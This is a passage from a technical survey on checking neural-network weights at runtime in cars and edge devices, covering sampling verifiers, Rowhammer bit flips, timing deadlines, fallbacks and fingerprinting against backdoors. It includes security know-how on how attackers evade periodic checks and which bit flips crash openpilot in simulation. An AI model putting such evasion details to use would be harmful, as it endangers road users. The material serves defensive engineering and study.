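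### Random layers in a trusted execution environment

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for companies that sell devices with a language model installed and want to stop resellers from replacing the model with an unauthorised one. Before deployment, software adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a watermark, a secret pattern of about 20 bits on average. The pattern appears when the layer processes certain stored inputs and a secret matrix converts the layer's output into bits.

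A timer in a trusted execution environment starts a check after every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) the model produces. The system copies a few random layers into the protected memory, runs the stored inputs through them and decodes the watermark. If a single bit is wrong, it stops the model. The check is asynchronous, so the user may already have read the text by then.

The formula for sampling blocks applies to layers too. An attacker who tampers with k of N layers escapes t rounds of s layers each with probability

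P(evasion) = (C(N − k, s) / C(N, s))ᵗ

In the team's example, an attacker alters four of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights. A round that checks four randomly sampled layers has a 61% chance of missing all the altered ones, and ten rounds have a 0.7% chance. If only one layer is altered, ten rounds miss it 31% of the time. The last column below gives the text length needed to find one altered layer with 99% probability, assuming that the check recognises the change whenever it reads that layer.

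| Model | Layers | Sampled per round | Tokens for 99% detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 1B | 16 | 2 | 3,500 |
| Llama 3 3B | 28 | 2 | 6,300 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4 | 3,500 |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | 36 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Phi-4 15B | 40 | 6 | 2,900 |

The tests ran on an Android device with an eight-core Arm processor and 16 GB of memory. On average, AttestLLM increased the time per token by 9.3% for models with 4-bit weights and 8.3% for models with 8-bit weights. Energy use rose by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the trusted execution environment increased the time per token by 473% and 626%.

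A watermark can remain valid after a small change to the weights, because it depends on a layer's output for only a few inputs, and each bit of its pattern changes only if that output moves far enough. When Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of Llama 3 8B, all four failed the check, but retraining changes many weights at once. They did not test bit flips.

In another experiment, the team embedded a watermark in Llama 3 1B and then rounded the weights to 4 bits without adjusting the watermark afterwards. This rounding changes almost every weight, yet 87.5% of the layers still passed the check. Because the other layers failed, the team repairs the watermark after rounding. Every layer of the authorised model then passes, but the repair does not make the check sensitive to changes in single weights.

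The same sampling procedure could check integrity if the verifier computed a keyed digest of each copied layer, which would detect any change in those layers. Four layers of Qwen3-8B hold roughly 0.9 GB at 8 bits per weight. At the 1.1 GB/s listed for BLAKE2 on a desktop core, hashing them would take about 0.8 s, spread over 100 tokens. It would take longer on a phone processor.

### What an isolated verifier can and cannot see

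AttestLLM addresses several weaknesses of an ordinary verifier. It chooses layers at random inside the trusted execution environment, and a timer stops the model if the expected data do not arrive. However, it relies on the operating system to report which memory pages belong to the model. It also monitors those pages for modifications, but Rowhammer flips bits without writing to the pages, so the monitoring would probably miss the attack.

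Protected memory is often small. Zhang and colleagues give 10 to 32 MB as typical for TrustZone, the usual trusted execution environment on Arm processors, and had to use virtualisation to obtain 512 MB. Storing a 32-byte digest for each 4 KB block takes 2.3 MB for Apollo, which fits in the typical TrustZone memory, but 62.5 MB for an 8 GB model, which exceeds it.

Naskar sketches a way to avoid this for encrypted weights that would also work for ordinary ones. A Merkle tree, like the one Gan and Ghodsi compute on a GPU, combines all the blocks' digests into a single root digest, and only the root has to be in protected memory. To check one block of an 8 GB model, the verifier hashes the block, combines the result with about 21 stored digests on the way up the tree, and compares the outcome with the root. Altering the block or any of those digests produces a different root. The digests are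 short, so reading them adds less than a fifth to the data read for the block.

The GPU is harder to isolate. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes that some server GPUs have trusted execution hardware but the Jetson Orin does not. On the Orin, the verifier has to run on the CPU or a separate chip.

WarpGuard is a prototype that checks whether programs on the CPU and GPU follow permitted paths through their code. It is intended for robots with an isolated safety monitor that can slow or stop them. On a Jetson Orin Nano, eight networks ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower with the coarser version of the check, though ResNet-50 still processed 82 images per second. The check could detect some attacks that leave the weights correct, but Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data in the GPU. A car would therefore also need a weight check, and the slowdown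 is large compared with SAVE's 8%.

### Keeping a check within its budget

To protect a deadline, the system has to limit how long the verifier can run in any round. The simplest limit is a fixed time per round. A desktop core takes 2.7 ms to compute BLAKE2 digests for 1% of Apollo's blocks, so a scheduler could reserve 3 ms of every 50 ms for the verifier, interrupt it when that time is up, and resume it in the next round.

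Giving the verifier low priority also protects inference, but a busy system might then rarely run it. If the system skips half the rounds, the detection time doubles. A fixed reservation prevents this as long as the scheduler enforces it, and the verifier can include the number of blocks it has read in its regular message to the safety controller. Engineers should calculate the detection time from the guaranteed number of reads.

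A verifier that uses small blocks can yield to inference quickly. A CPU can pause hashing almost immediately, but a transfer by the copy engine may have to finish before other work can start. Moving a 200 MB layer at 32 GB/s takes 6 ms, whereas moving a 4 KB block takes well under a thousandth of that, even with some start-up time.

None of these measures controls the memory bus. Zhang and Ma ran typical robot tasks on the CPU of a DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share memory, while a language model generated text on the GPU. The CPU tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. Restricting the language model to a sixth of the GPU's processing units made little difference to the slowdown, since even those could keep the memory busy. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose GPU had its own memory.

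Their scheduler, Ripple, limits memory traffic instead. It divides inference into groups of layers that can pause in between, and uses each CPU task's deadline to calculate how many bytes the GPU may read before then. Of the methods they tested, only Ripple consistently met the target of at most 2% missed CPU deadlines while also meeting the deadlines of a vision-language model and letting the text-producing model make progress. For a task that runs every 50 ms, that target still allows one miss every 2.5 s on average, so meeting it would not guarantee that a car's brakes respond on time.

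A weight check would be easy to include in such a byte budget because the exact amount of data it will read is known in advance. The experiment also suggests that inference may slow a verifier on the CPU more than the verifier slows inference. If the verifier runs at half speed whenever the network is busy, the detection-time estimate has to account for that.

### Why an average is not a deadline

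Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, measured variation in inference time on a Jetson Orin Nano. A small image classifier running on the CPU took 14.5 ms per image on an otherwise idle computer. With other programs using 25% of the CPU, the average rose to 33.4 ms, and the slowest 1% of inferences took more than 111 ms. At ten images per second, the system would miss a 100 ms limit at least once every ten seconds on average, even though its average inference time is well under that limit.

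The same network on the GPU stayed at 10.6 ms under every load, which is encouraging for a verifier that runs on the CPU. However, the network was small, and the memory test filled up to 90% of the memory without necessarily using much bandwidth. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) reports that, with larger workloads, short bursts of data from cameras and other devices can stall inference on a Jetson AGX Orin even when the average bandwidth looks sufficient. Some robot-control models fell from 30 outputs per second to between 6 and 12 under a realistic sensor load. A copy engine that moves weights in bursts could have a similar effect.

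A verifier could also run in a reserved part of the GPU. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how well such divisions work by running several networks at once. None of their tests included an integrity check, but a verifier would compete with inference much as those networks competed with each other.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides both the processing units and the memory of an NVIDIA A100 server card, gave the best separation. Even with MIG, a large network sometimes missed its time limit. The Jetson boards do not support MIG. Their alternative, Green Contexts, divides the processing units but not the memory.

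On the Orin Nano, the smallest possible partition was half the GPU, which reduced the highest reliable speed of ResNet-18 from 127 to 70 images per second. That is a large reduction for a verifier that reads 3 MB per round. Running two networks also brought the board close to its 20 W power limit, and the GPU's clock speed at times fell to about half. Both networks then missed deadlines, although each had its own processing units. On the larger AGX Orin, which had spare power, the networks barely interfered with each other. Engineers therefore need to test a verifier at the vehicle's real power limit.

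Martín and colleagues found each network's highest speed by raising it until an inference was late, then confirmed it with three batches of 1,000 inferences. These tests cannot establish the worst case. If no inference is late in n independent runs, the true rate of late inferences is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs that limit is 0.1%, so at 20 images per second, one image could still be late every 50 seconds. To rule out more than one per hour at the same confidence, engineers would need about 216,000 runs with no late inferences, or three hours of driving. They would also have to test under the worst conditions, such as a hot computer with every camera active.

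### Repairs in the time left over

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) tests a weight check against deadlines. The system runs two networks of the same design with different weights and averages their answers. It also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. Before each inference, it recomputes these sums and compares them with the stored values. If a layer fails this check, separate checksums identify which network has changed.

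NAPER then continues with the healthy network and repairs the other in the time left before the next image. It subtracts the healthy weights from the stored sums to recover the damaged ones. A scheduler starts a network only if the longest detection and inference times observed so far fit into the remaining time:

detection time + inference time ≤ time until the deadline

On a Jetson Nano processing four images per second, NAPER met every deadline even with bit flips injected five times in 50 images. A simpler scheme that reloaded clean weights from disk missed some deadlines. Rajagede and colleagues note that they measured their worst-case times but did not prove them, and that they designed the system for uses that tolerate an occasional late answer. NAPER's check is synchronous and reads all the weights, so the results tell us more about scheduling repairs than about scheduling sampling.

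No published system appears to combine random sampling of raw weights, asynchronous checking and real-time deadlines. The table shows how close existing work comes.

| Work | What it checks | When | Test against deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | All weights | One layer behind inference | None, only latency |
| Zhang and colleagues | Watermarks in random layers | Every 100 tokens | None |
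| Rajagede and colleagues | All weights of two networks | Before inference, with repairs later | Four images per second |
| *FATCAT* | All weights or the most safety-critical ones | In idle periods or at set intervals | None, a proposal only |

The missing combination does not look especially hard to build, since each part works separately. But no one has measured its effect on the slowest inferences, which a car maker would need to know.

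### Attacks between two checks

Li and colleagues object to periodic checks in general. They cite DeepHammer, an earlier Rowhammer attack on neural networks, as evidence that an attacker can alter weights during operation and evade such checks. Their own method, RADAR, therefore examines weights as the processor fetches them.

In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) reply that longer intervals between checks can be enough because Rowhammer is slow. A flip often takes tens of thousands of memory accesses, and in one set of GPU experiments, finding an effective flip took about 30 hours per memory bank. Their system still checks a language model after every request, before the user sees the answer.

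The reply works better for attacks that need many flips. If an attacker needs 13 flips and manages one per minute, a verifier that samples 1% of Apollo's blocks every 50 ms runs 1,200 rounds between the first flip and the second. The chance that every round misses the first flip is about six in a million, so the verifier would almost certainly raise the alarm before the attack was complete.

An attack that needs only one flip gives no such warning. Most of the 30 hours goes into finding memory cells that flip, which an attacker can do before touching any weights. After the flip, the network may produce a harmful output on the very next image. Li and colleagues are therefore right that a periodic check leaves a gap for this attack.

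Whether the gap is acceptable depends on what the system can still do after the alarm. Li and colleagues mention stopping all decisions, fetching clean weights or handing over to a second system. For changes that last, an asynchronous check is good enough if the system detects the change and switches to a fallback before the altered network can cause harm. The time available depends on the vehicle and the traffic around it. SAVE's delay of one layer is short by this standard, but a 1% sample takes up to 23 s to find a single tampered block with 99% probability, which is too long if the car is already steering towards an obstacle.

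### Changing the model without a false alarm

Weights also change for legitimate reasons. If an update replaces the weights and the verifier's reference values at different times, every round will raise a false alarm until both are replaced. Switching the verifier off during the update avoids these alarms but gives an attacker an opportunity to tamper with the weights.

Loading the new model into a separate area of memory while the old one keeps running under the old reference values is safer. The developer signs the new reference values together with the model and a version number. The verifier checks the signature, reads the entire new model once, and then switches the network and itself to the new version in one step between two inferences. With a tree of digests, the verifier switches by replacing the root. If there is enough memory for both models, the old one can remain as a fallback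 until the new one has proved reliable.

The version number prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old model with a known weakness. The old model's signature and digests are still valid, so the verifier has to store the newest version number it has accepted and reject anything older.

In *INTELLECT-2*, when a newly downloaded set of weights did not match its digest, the receiving computer moved on to the next set instead of retrying, because the failed set would soon be out of date. If a car's model update fails the same check, the car can keep its old model and download the update again later.

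The work required after a model update depends on the kind of reference value. Computing new digests takes one pass through the weights. SAVE also has to repeat its analysis of which bits are vulnerable, which took less than 10 s for a completely new model. AttestLLM needs a new watermark, which the team embedded on a server with four GPUs before the model went onto the device. Digests are the simplest choice for a car maker that updates its neural network every few weeks.

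## Trials on vehicles and the time available to react

An asynchronous check lets a car drive on altered weights for a while, so the car's designers need to know how long this is safe. Car makers already ask this about other faults. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls the limit the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that this is the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event it could cause.

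For a weight check, four delays have to fit into that interval:

wait for the altered block + comparison + alarm + switch to the fallback < fault-tolerant time interval

*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) says the standard divides the left-hand side into detection time and reaction time, which ends when the vehicle is in a safe state. With sampling, the wait is usually by far the longest of the four delays. The table shows how far a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) during the waits for one tampered block in Apollo. Except in the first row, the verifier reads 1% of the blocks every 50 ms.

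| Check | Wait | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| All blocks in every round | up to 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| Sweep, average | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Sweep, longest | 5 s | 150 m |
| Random sample, average | 5 s | 150 m |
| Random sample, 99% of cases | 23 s | 690 m |

The length of the interval is harder to determine. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 tells engineers to divide the interval among the steps but gives very little guidance on how. Engineers also tend to judge subjectively when a hazard begins, according to the 2024 paper on determining these intervals. Researchers can get better estimates by altering a network's weights in a simulator and timing the effects.

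### How altered weights affect driving

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator: openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives by itself. In each run, the team flipped two bits of one 32-bit weight and let the network drive along a curved road. They chose the weight either at random or from the 50 most important, ranked by the same product of weight and gradient that HASHTAG uses. They counted it as a hazard if the car followed another too closely or clearly left its lane.

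| System | Altered weight | Hazard | Accident | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| openpilot | random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| openpilot | one of the top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |
| Learning by Cheating | random | 5.9% | 5.9% | no driver |
| Learning by Cheating | one of the top 50 | 14% | 14% | no driver |

Neither system caused a hazard when its weights were unaltered. About 97% of the random errors in openpilot also caused no hazard, but more than a fifth made it return control to the driver. Hazards would probably be more common if no driver could take over. Learning by Cheating has no safety checks of its own, and every hazard it caused ended in an accident.

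Openpilot's own checks were worse at catching errors in important weights. Its most common alert, which means that the planner can't find a workable path, appeared in 19.8% of runs with random errors but only 4.0% of runs with errors in the top 50 weights. Comparing weights avoids this weakness because it detects a changed bit even when the network's output looks plausible.

These runs reveal little about reaction time, because the weights were already wrong when the car set off. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, changed openpilot's weights while it was driving. Their car travelled at 35 mph (56 km/h), initially 50 m behind another vehicle. They used a search to pick two bits that, when flipped, would make the car accelerate, steer to one side, or both. A set of rules triggered the flips at a dangerous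 moment, such as when the gap to the car in front was short.

Bit flips caused a collision in 85.5% of 400 runs. Flips that steered the car to the right led to a hazard after 1.3 s and an accident after 2.9 s. The slowest combination, acceleration with steering to the left, took 7.0 s to cause a hazard and 7.3 s to cause an accident. The same kind of flips made at random moments still caused collisions in 80.5% of runs, so choosing the right bits matters much more to an attacker than timing. On a newer openpilot version with 16-bit weights, the attack caused a collision in 27.5% of runs.

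Random flips caused almost no hazards in this study, but Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in those runs. Their search could also choose exponent bits, which change a weight much more, so the difference in hazards may partly reflect the type of bit flipped.

Both teams flipped two bits so that ECC couldn't correct them. But with ECC on, two errors in one unit of memory would normally stop the program, so the car would lose its network rather than drive on with wrong weights. In Zhao and colleagues' search, the two flips could also be in different weights, and ECC might then correct both. The simulations are therefore most relevant to cars without ECC and to attackers who can overwrite memory.

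The evidence is thinner for Apollo. Schmedding and colleagues counted 2.4 billion single-bit errors and 74 billion double-bit errors that could occur in its convolution layers, far too many to test one by one. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that injected camera and lidar faults made Apollo drive unsafely, including in physical experiments, but we can't infer from this how quickly a wrong weight would become dangerous.

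### Sampling against a 1.3-second limit

None of these simulations included an integrity check, but they give a deadline for one. Suppose the fault-tolerant time interval is 1.3 s, and the comparison, alarm and switch together take 0.1 s. The verifier then has 1.2 s, or 24 rounds, to find a single tampered block. If it reads 726 blocks per round, as in the earlier example, its chances are as follows.

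| Model | Sweep | Random sample each round |
|---|---:|---:|
| openpilot (5,676 blocks) | 100%, within 0.4 s | 96% |
| Apollo (72,608 blocks) | 24% | 21% |

A sweep would protect openpilot with time to spare. For Apollo, the verifier would have to read 4.2% of the blocks per round, or about 250 MB/s, to complete a sweep in time. Random sampling would need 17.5% per round, or about 1 GB/s, for a 99% chance of reading a given block in time. Hashing at that rate with BLAKE2 would keep a desktop core busy almost all the time.

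The 1.3 s is probably an average over many runs, but ISO 26262 requires the minimum, so the real limit may be shorter. The limit will also depend on speed, traffic and lane width.

With random sampling, a designer can state only the probability of missing the deadline. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) recommends treating timing as a probability in general, and matching that probability to the failure rate the safety goal allows. For example, if a dangerous memory fault occurred once in a million hours of driving, openpilot's 4% rate of late detection would mean about one late detection in 27 million hours. This calculation doesn't work for attacks, because nobody knows how often they will happen and an attacker can repeat a successful one in many cars.

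### A small car that hashes its files

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) reports the most direct vehicle trial. It used a QCar, a one-tenth-scale research car with cameras, lidar and a Jetson Orin computer. A YOLOv8 neural network detected objects such as stop signs and pedestrians. The computer periodically calculated a SHA-256 digest of the network's weights and configuration files and compared it with a reference value stored in a protected location. After a mismatch, the car switched to a trusted fallback module, restored the files and kept driving.

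The team drove the car at 0.5 to 1.75 m/s and hashed the files every 1, 3 or 5 s. They tampered with the software five times under each condition, and the check detected every change. Detection is almost guaranteed when a check hashes whole files and the change stays in place, so this result mainly shows that the checking software worked. Five detections per condition would be weak evidence on their own, because a check that misses a third of all changes would still catch five in a row 13% of the time.

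Tsai and colleagues tested asynchronous checking on a vehicle, but not sampling. They describe hashing files rather than the weights loaded in memory, so their check would miss changes made only in memory, such as Rowhammer bit flips. A verifier on the Jetson Orin's CPU could in principle read the loaded weights from the shared memory instead, but somebody would have to build and test it.

Most of the tampering examples involve settings. An attacker could raise the confidence required to report an object, or swap the labels of two kinds of road sign. In one demonstration, the attack changed a stop-sign threshold from 5 to 100, and without the defence the car drove past the sign. Any integrity check should cover such settings, because correct weights are little use if the program discards the network's detections.

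### Thirty milliseconds between five-second checks

In one timeline, the attack began at 25.00 s, detection took 0.030 s and restoration took another 0.002 s. Detection can't typically be that fast, because the verifier in the trial checked only every 1, 3 or 5 s. If tampering happens at a random moment, the average wait for the next check is half the interval, which is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 s. The chance that a check starts within 0.030 s is 3% for the shortest interval and 0.6% for the longest.

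Tsai and colleagues don't explain the difference. The attack and the check may have started together, since 25 s is a multiple of both 1 s and 5 s. The 0.030 s would then include the hashing and comparison but not the wait.

In an earlier paper about the same car, *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats* (2025), Tsai and Hariri report an even shorter detection time of 0.001 s, again for an attack at 25 s. At 1.1 GB/s, a processor can hash only about 1 MB in that time, so the figure may cover just a small configuration file or the comparison itself. A car maker should plan by adding these measurements to the average and longest waits.

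The 2025 paper is more useful on whether the car then behaved correctly. With the defence, 27 of 30 runs succeeded, and without it none did. Traffic violations fell by about two thirds, from 16.7 to 5.6 per kilometre. The car did worse at higher speed, and at 1.75 m/s it responded correctly to a pedestrian in only one test. Tsai and Hariri found that the result depended strongly on the interval between checks and suggest adjusting it. The car can therefore react too late even when the detection rate is 100%.

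Their formula for the chance of a successful defence expresses the same idea:

P(defence) = η · e^(−λt) · (1 − μv) · δ

Here t is the detection delay, v the speed, η how well the check works under ideal conditions, and δ a factor for the type of object and attack. The constants λ and μ describe how much delay and speed reduce the chance of success. Tsai and Hariri leave validation of the formula to future work, so it can't yet predict how a full-size car would perform.

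The results are also difficult to scale up because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The team multiplies speeds by ten, so the QCar's 1.75 m/s represents 17.5 m/s (63 km/h). If the QCar and a real car both brake at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road, the QCar stops in 0.19 m, which represents 1.9 m at full scale, but the real car needs 19 m. The QCar therefore has much more time left for detection than a real car would.

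### Control units that check each other

A modern car also contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that operate its brakes, steering and other parts. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) presents DACER, a system designed to find and remove malicious software from these units. DACER combines random sampling with checks during operation, but it checks firmware in flash storage instead of a neural network's weights in memory.

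In DACER, an isolated program on each control unit checks a random part of that unit's firmware. If it finds a change, the flash controller restores the previous version. The units also challenge each other at random. A unit can answer correctly only while its isolated program has found no changes. The other units report a wrong or missing answer to the car's main computer, so malicious software cannot easily hide a failed check by blocking the alarm.

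The team built a test bench from six Raspberry Pi computers on a CAN bus, the network that connects control units in most cars. Producing and verifying the proof for a 200 KiB sample took 71.5 ms in total, and restoring the firmware took 1.3 s. At that speed, the proof for a 1% sample of Apollo's weights would take about one second, so a driving computer would need much faster hardware or a simpler digest.

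Dafoe and colleagues also calculated how long it takes for the main computer to learn of a problem. If a unit checks itself every T seconds and each check finds the change with probability p, the average wait is

T/p − T/2

The formula subtracts T/2 because the malicious software arrives, on average, halfway between two checks. With a check every 4 s and a detection probability of 98.2%, the average wait for detection is 2.1 s. Reporting adds another 39 s on average, because the units challenge one of 20 at random every 2 s. The total is about 41 s, in which a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 1.2 km. Challenging eight units at a time reduces the total to 6.1 s, so the reporting schedule can matter more than the sampling rate.

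The 98.2% is also the probability of detecting a fairly large change, one that alters 1% of the blocks, by reading about 400 blocks at random. If only one block had changed and each check read 1% of the firmware, detection would take 398 s on average. Malicious software usually takes up more than one block, but an attack on weights may alter only one.

### How old a match can be

A successful check can also go out of date, because it shows only that a block was correct when the verifier last read it. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for vehicles and roadside equipment in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*. In their scenario, an ambulance asks a traffic light to turn green. The roadside computer has to confirm that its own software is intact and answer before the ambulance arrives.

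The team simulated the ambulance and the junction but ran the checks on real hardware, using a microcontroller as the vehicle's unit and a Linux computer with a security chip as the roadside unit. Across 50 trials with no other network traffic, an answer took 423 ms on average, and 95% arrived within 559 ms. The integrity query accounted for only 33 ms of the average.

Nikou and colleagues require the age of the last integrity check plus the time to answer to be no longer than the ambulance's travel time to the junction. If v is its speed, L the time to answer and A the age of the check when the request arrives, the ambulance has to send its request from a distance of at least

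d = v(L + A)

At 110 km/h, with L = 559 ms, a vehicle needs 17 m if the check has only just finished. If the roadside computer checks itself every 2 s and the last check is 2 s old, the vehicle needs 78 m. With a 10 s interval, which the software also allows, the distance can reach 323 m. Lengthening the interval from 2 s to 10 s ruled out 22 of the 60 combinations of speed, distance and age that the team considered, while making the answers five times slower ruled out 19.

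The same reasoning applies inside a car. Before a risky manoeuvre such as overtaking, a planner could check how long ago the verifier last read all the weights. When the verifier sweeps Apollo's weights, the oldest match is almost 5 s old. The car could first run a full check, which would take about 11 ms for Apollo with xxHash on a desktop core, and start overtaking only if the weights pass.

### Restoring, switching or stopping

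A check helps only if the car can do something useful after the alarm. The table compares the main options for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

| Response | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the weights | about 11 ms for all of Apollo at desktop copying speed | An attacker may change them again |
| Switch to a second model that is already running | about one image, or 50 ms | Needs a second computer to be independent |
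| Stop the car | 4 s if it brakes hard, 10 s at 3 m/s² | Needs working perception until it has stopped |
| Return control to the driver | depends on the driver | The driver may not be paying attention |

Restoring the weights is fast and suits random faults, provided the clean copy is intact. Some networks, such as openpilot's, carry information from one image to the next. After a repair, this information may still contain errors from the altered weights, so the system should reset it as well. Repeating the affected calculation, as SAVE does, helps only if the verifier finds the error quickly.

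The QCar leaves its fallback as soon as the digests match again, so an attacker who can still write to the files after the weights are restored could force it to switch back and forth. It would be safer for the car to stay on the fallback until it has parked and a technician has found the cause.

A second model on separate hardware also protects against failures that stop the whole computer. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a robot system with two computers, one of which keeps working during the roughly 40 s the other takes to restart. The fallback model must not come from the same altered file, and it needs its own integrity check. A smaller model is easier to check in full, and it only has to drive well enough to reach a safe place.

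Even hard braking from 30 m/s takes longer to stop a car than the 1.3 s in which an altered network may steer it out of its lane. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that an autonomous Renault Mégane came to a full stop 1.07 s after its safety system detected a steering fault. At 8 m/s², a car loses only about 8.6 m/s in that time, so the Mégane must have been moving slowly. On a motorway, the car has to switch to a trustworthy model before stopping, and let that model control the stop.

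Restarting a control unit raises a similar problem. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a car might need to brake while its brake controller is restarting. DACER therefore restores the firmware in storage immediately but lets the main computer control when the unit restarts. The malicious software keeps running in memory until then, so the car may need to limit its speed or pull over.

### When the alarm is false

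A false alarm that stops a car on a motorway can cause a collision, and a driver who has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. Unlike methods that judge behaviour, comparing digests of the weights won't raise an alarm merely because the traffic looks unusual. This check can still give a false alarm if the reference value is damaged, an update is incomplete or the verifier makes an error. In the QCar study, a separate detector for attacks on the depth camera wrongly flagged 4% of normal samples.

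Even rare errors can cause frequent false alarms because the verifier makes so many comparisons. In the Apollo example, it checks 726 blocks 20 times a second, or about 52 million blocks per hour. One error in ten million comparisons would cause about five false alarms per hour. The verifier can prevent most of them by reading the block again, which takes a few microseconds. It should also check the reference value against a second copy. If the block matches on the second reading, the system should still record the event, since an attacker may have restored the weight between the two readings.

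Other alarms need more time to confirm. The two-computer robot system waits 50 ms before it treats a missing status message as a failure and 2 s before it reports a sensor fault, so that brief disturbances don't trigger a response. A car that waited 2 s to confirm a weight error would travel 60 m at 30 m/s and could miss a 1.3 s deadline.

An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose. In DACER, a compromised control unit can falsely report a healthy one until its self-check finds the malicious software. If two units are compromised and each has a 98.2% chance of being detected, the probability that at least one remains undetected is 3.6%. Dafoe and colleagues consider the harm small because the car restarts the healthy unit only when it is safe. The harm would be greater if every report made the car brake.

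A correct alarm can also lead to an unnecessary stop, since most random bit flips do not affect driving. If only one block has changed, the car could restore the weights, run a full check and continue if everything matches. If more blocks change, or the same one changes again, an attack or failing memory becomes more likely, and the car should switch to its fallback and find a safe place to stop.

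## Experiments that test outputs or power use instead of weights

A verifier can't always read a network's weights, because the supplier may license the network in a form that hides them or it may run on a chip whose memory other processors can't reach. The verifier can still give the network an input with a known correct output, compare the network's answers with those of a second network, or measure how much power the chip draws. These tests detect changes through their effects, so they can miss an altered weight that has had no effect so far. They can also detect some faults that leave every weight correct.

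The experiments mostly used image classifiers on ordinary computers, and one used a microcontroller. None ran on a vehicle or sampled blocks of weights. A system can run stored test inputs between normal inferences, as it would an asynchronous check. When a system uses a second network instead, the two networks' outputs normally have to match before the system uses them.

### Images that react to small changes

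The simplest test is to store a few images with the network's correct outputs, then run the images again later and compare the results. Ordinary photographs work poorly because most small changes to the weights do not change how the network classifies them. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) showed how to make images for which the network's outputs change more when the weights change.

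Let f(W, x) be the network's outputs for weights W and image x. If someone changes the weights by a small amount Δw, output i changes by roughly

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ (∂fᵢ/∂W) · Δw

Nobody knows Δw in advance, but a larger gradient ∂fᵢ/∂W generally means a larger change in the output. He and colleagues therefore look for the image that maximises

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

They start from an ordinary image, adjust its pixels step by step in the direction that increases S, and stop before the image looks noticeably different. This takes about 3.2 s per image and requires the weights. It is done before deployment, and the later test needs only the outputs.

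One image cannot test every weight, because many networks set a neuron's output to zero when its inputs add up to a negative number, and a weight that multiplies this zero has no effect on the result. The team therefore generated 500 images and selected a few that together activated as many neurons as possible. The table shows how often a test with these images missed an alteration when it compared only the predicted class.

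| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misclassified | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Stop signs read as a 100 km/h limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Weights stored at lower precision | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% |

With eight images, the miss rate for the last row fell to 0.04%, and the paper reports detection above 99.95% overall. When the test also compared probabilities to two decimal places, a single image detected the face recogniser's backdoor every time.

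However, the team calculated S only for the last layer's weights, because all the attacks known to them changed that layer, while bit flips can occur in any layer. The paper's guarantee of zero false alarms also holds only if the same image always produces exactly the same output. A test that compares probabilities would need some tolerance on hardware that adds numbers in a varying order.

### Tests that hide among normal queries

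*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for customers who don't trust the company that runs the model. A dishonest company could use a clean copy of the model for images it recognizes as tests and an altered one for everything else. The test images are therefore meant to look like normal ones.

It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The software adds noise to the code until the classifier's output changes, meaning the image has crossed a decision boundary between two classes. It then generates more images close to that boundary, where a small shift can change the output, and keeps those that look most natural. A trusted server supplies fresh images for each test.

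One image detected about 76% of backdoored networks on a ten-class dataset, and five images detected every backdoored network on every dataset. Five images also detected every network from which Wang and colleagues had removed 15% to 24% of the weights. They did not test bit flips.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with three newer ones on 270 altered image classifiers. One of the newer methods, from *SDBF* (Bai et al., 2025), places test images where the network's output changes most steeply. The table shows how often an image's predicted class changed after each kind of alteration.

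| Alteration | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | SDBF | Ordinary images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slight retraining of the last layer | 0.01% | 2.46% | 21.36% | 0.24% |
| Up to five bit flips | 0.03% | 25.74% | 48.01% | 2.33% |
| Smallest 5–40% of weights removed | 9.68% | 40.84% | 62.04% | 11.61% |
| Backdoor added by retraining | 30.61% | 49.76% | 79.42% | 6.44% |

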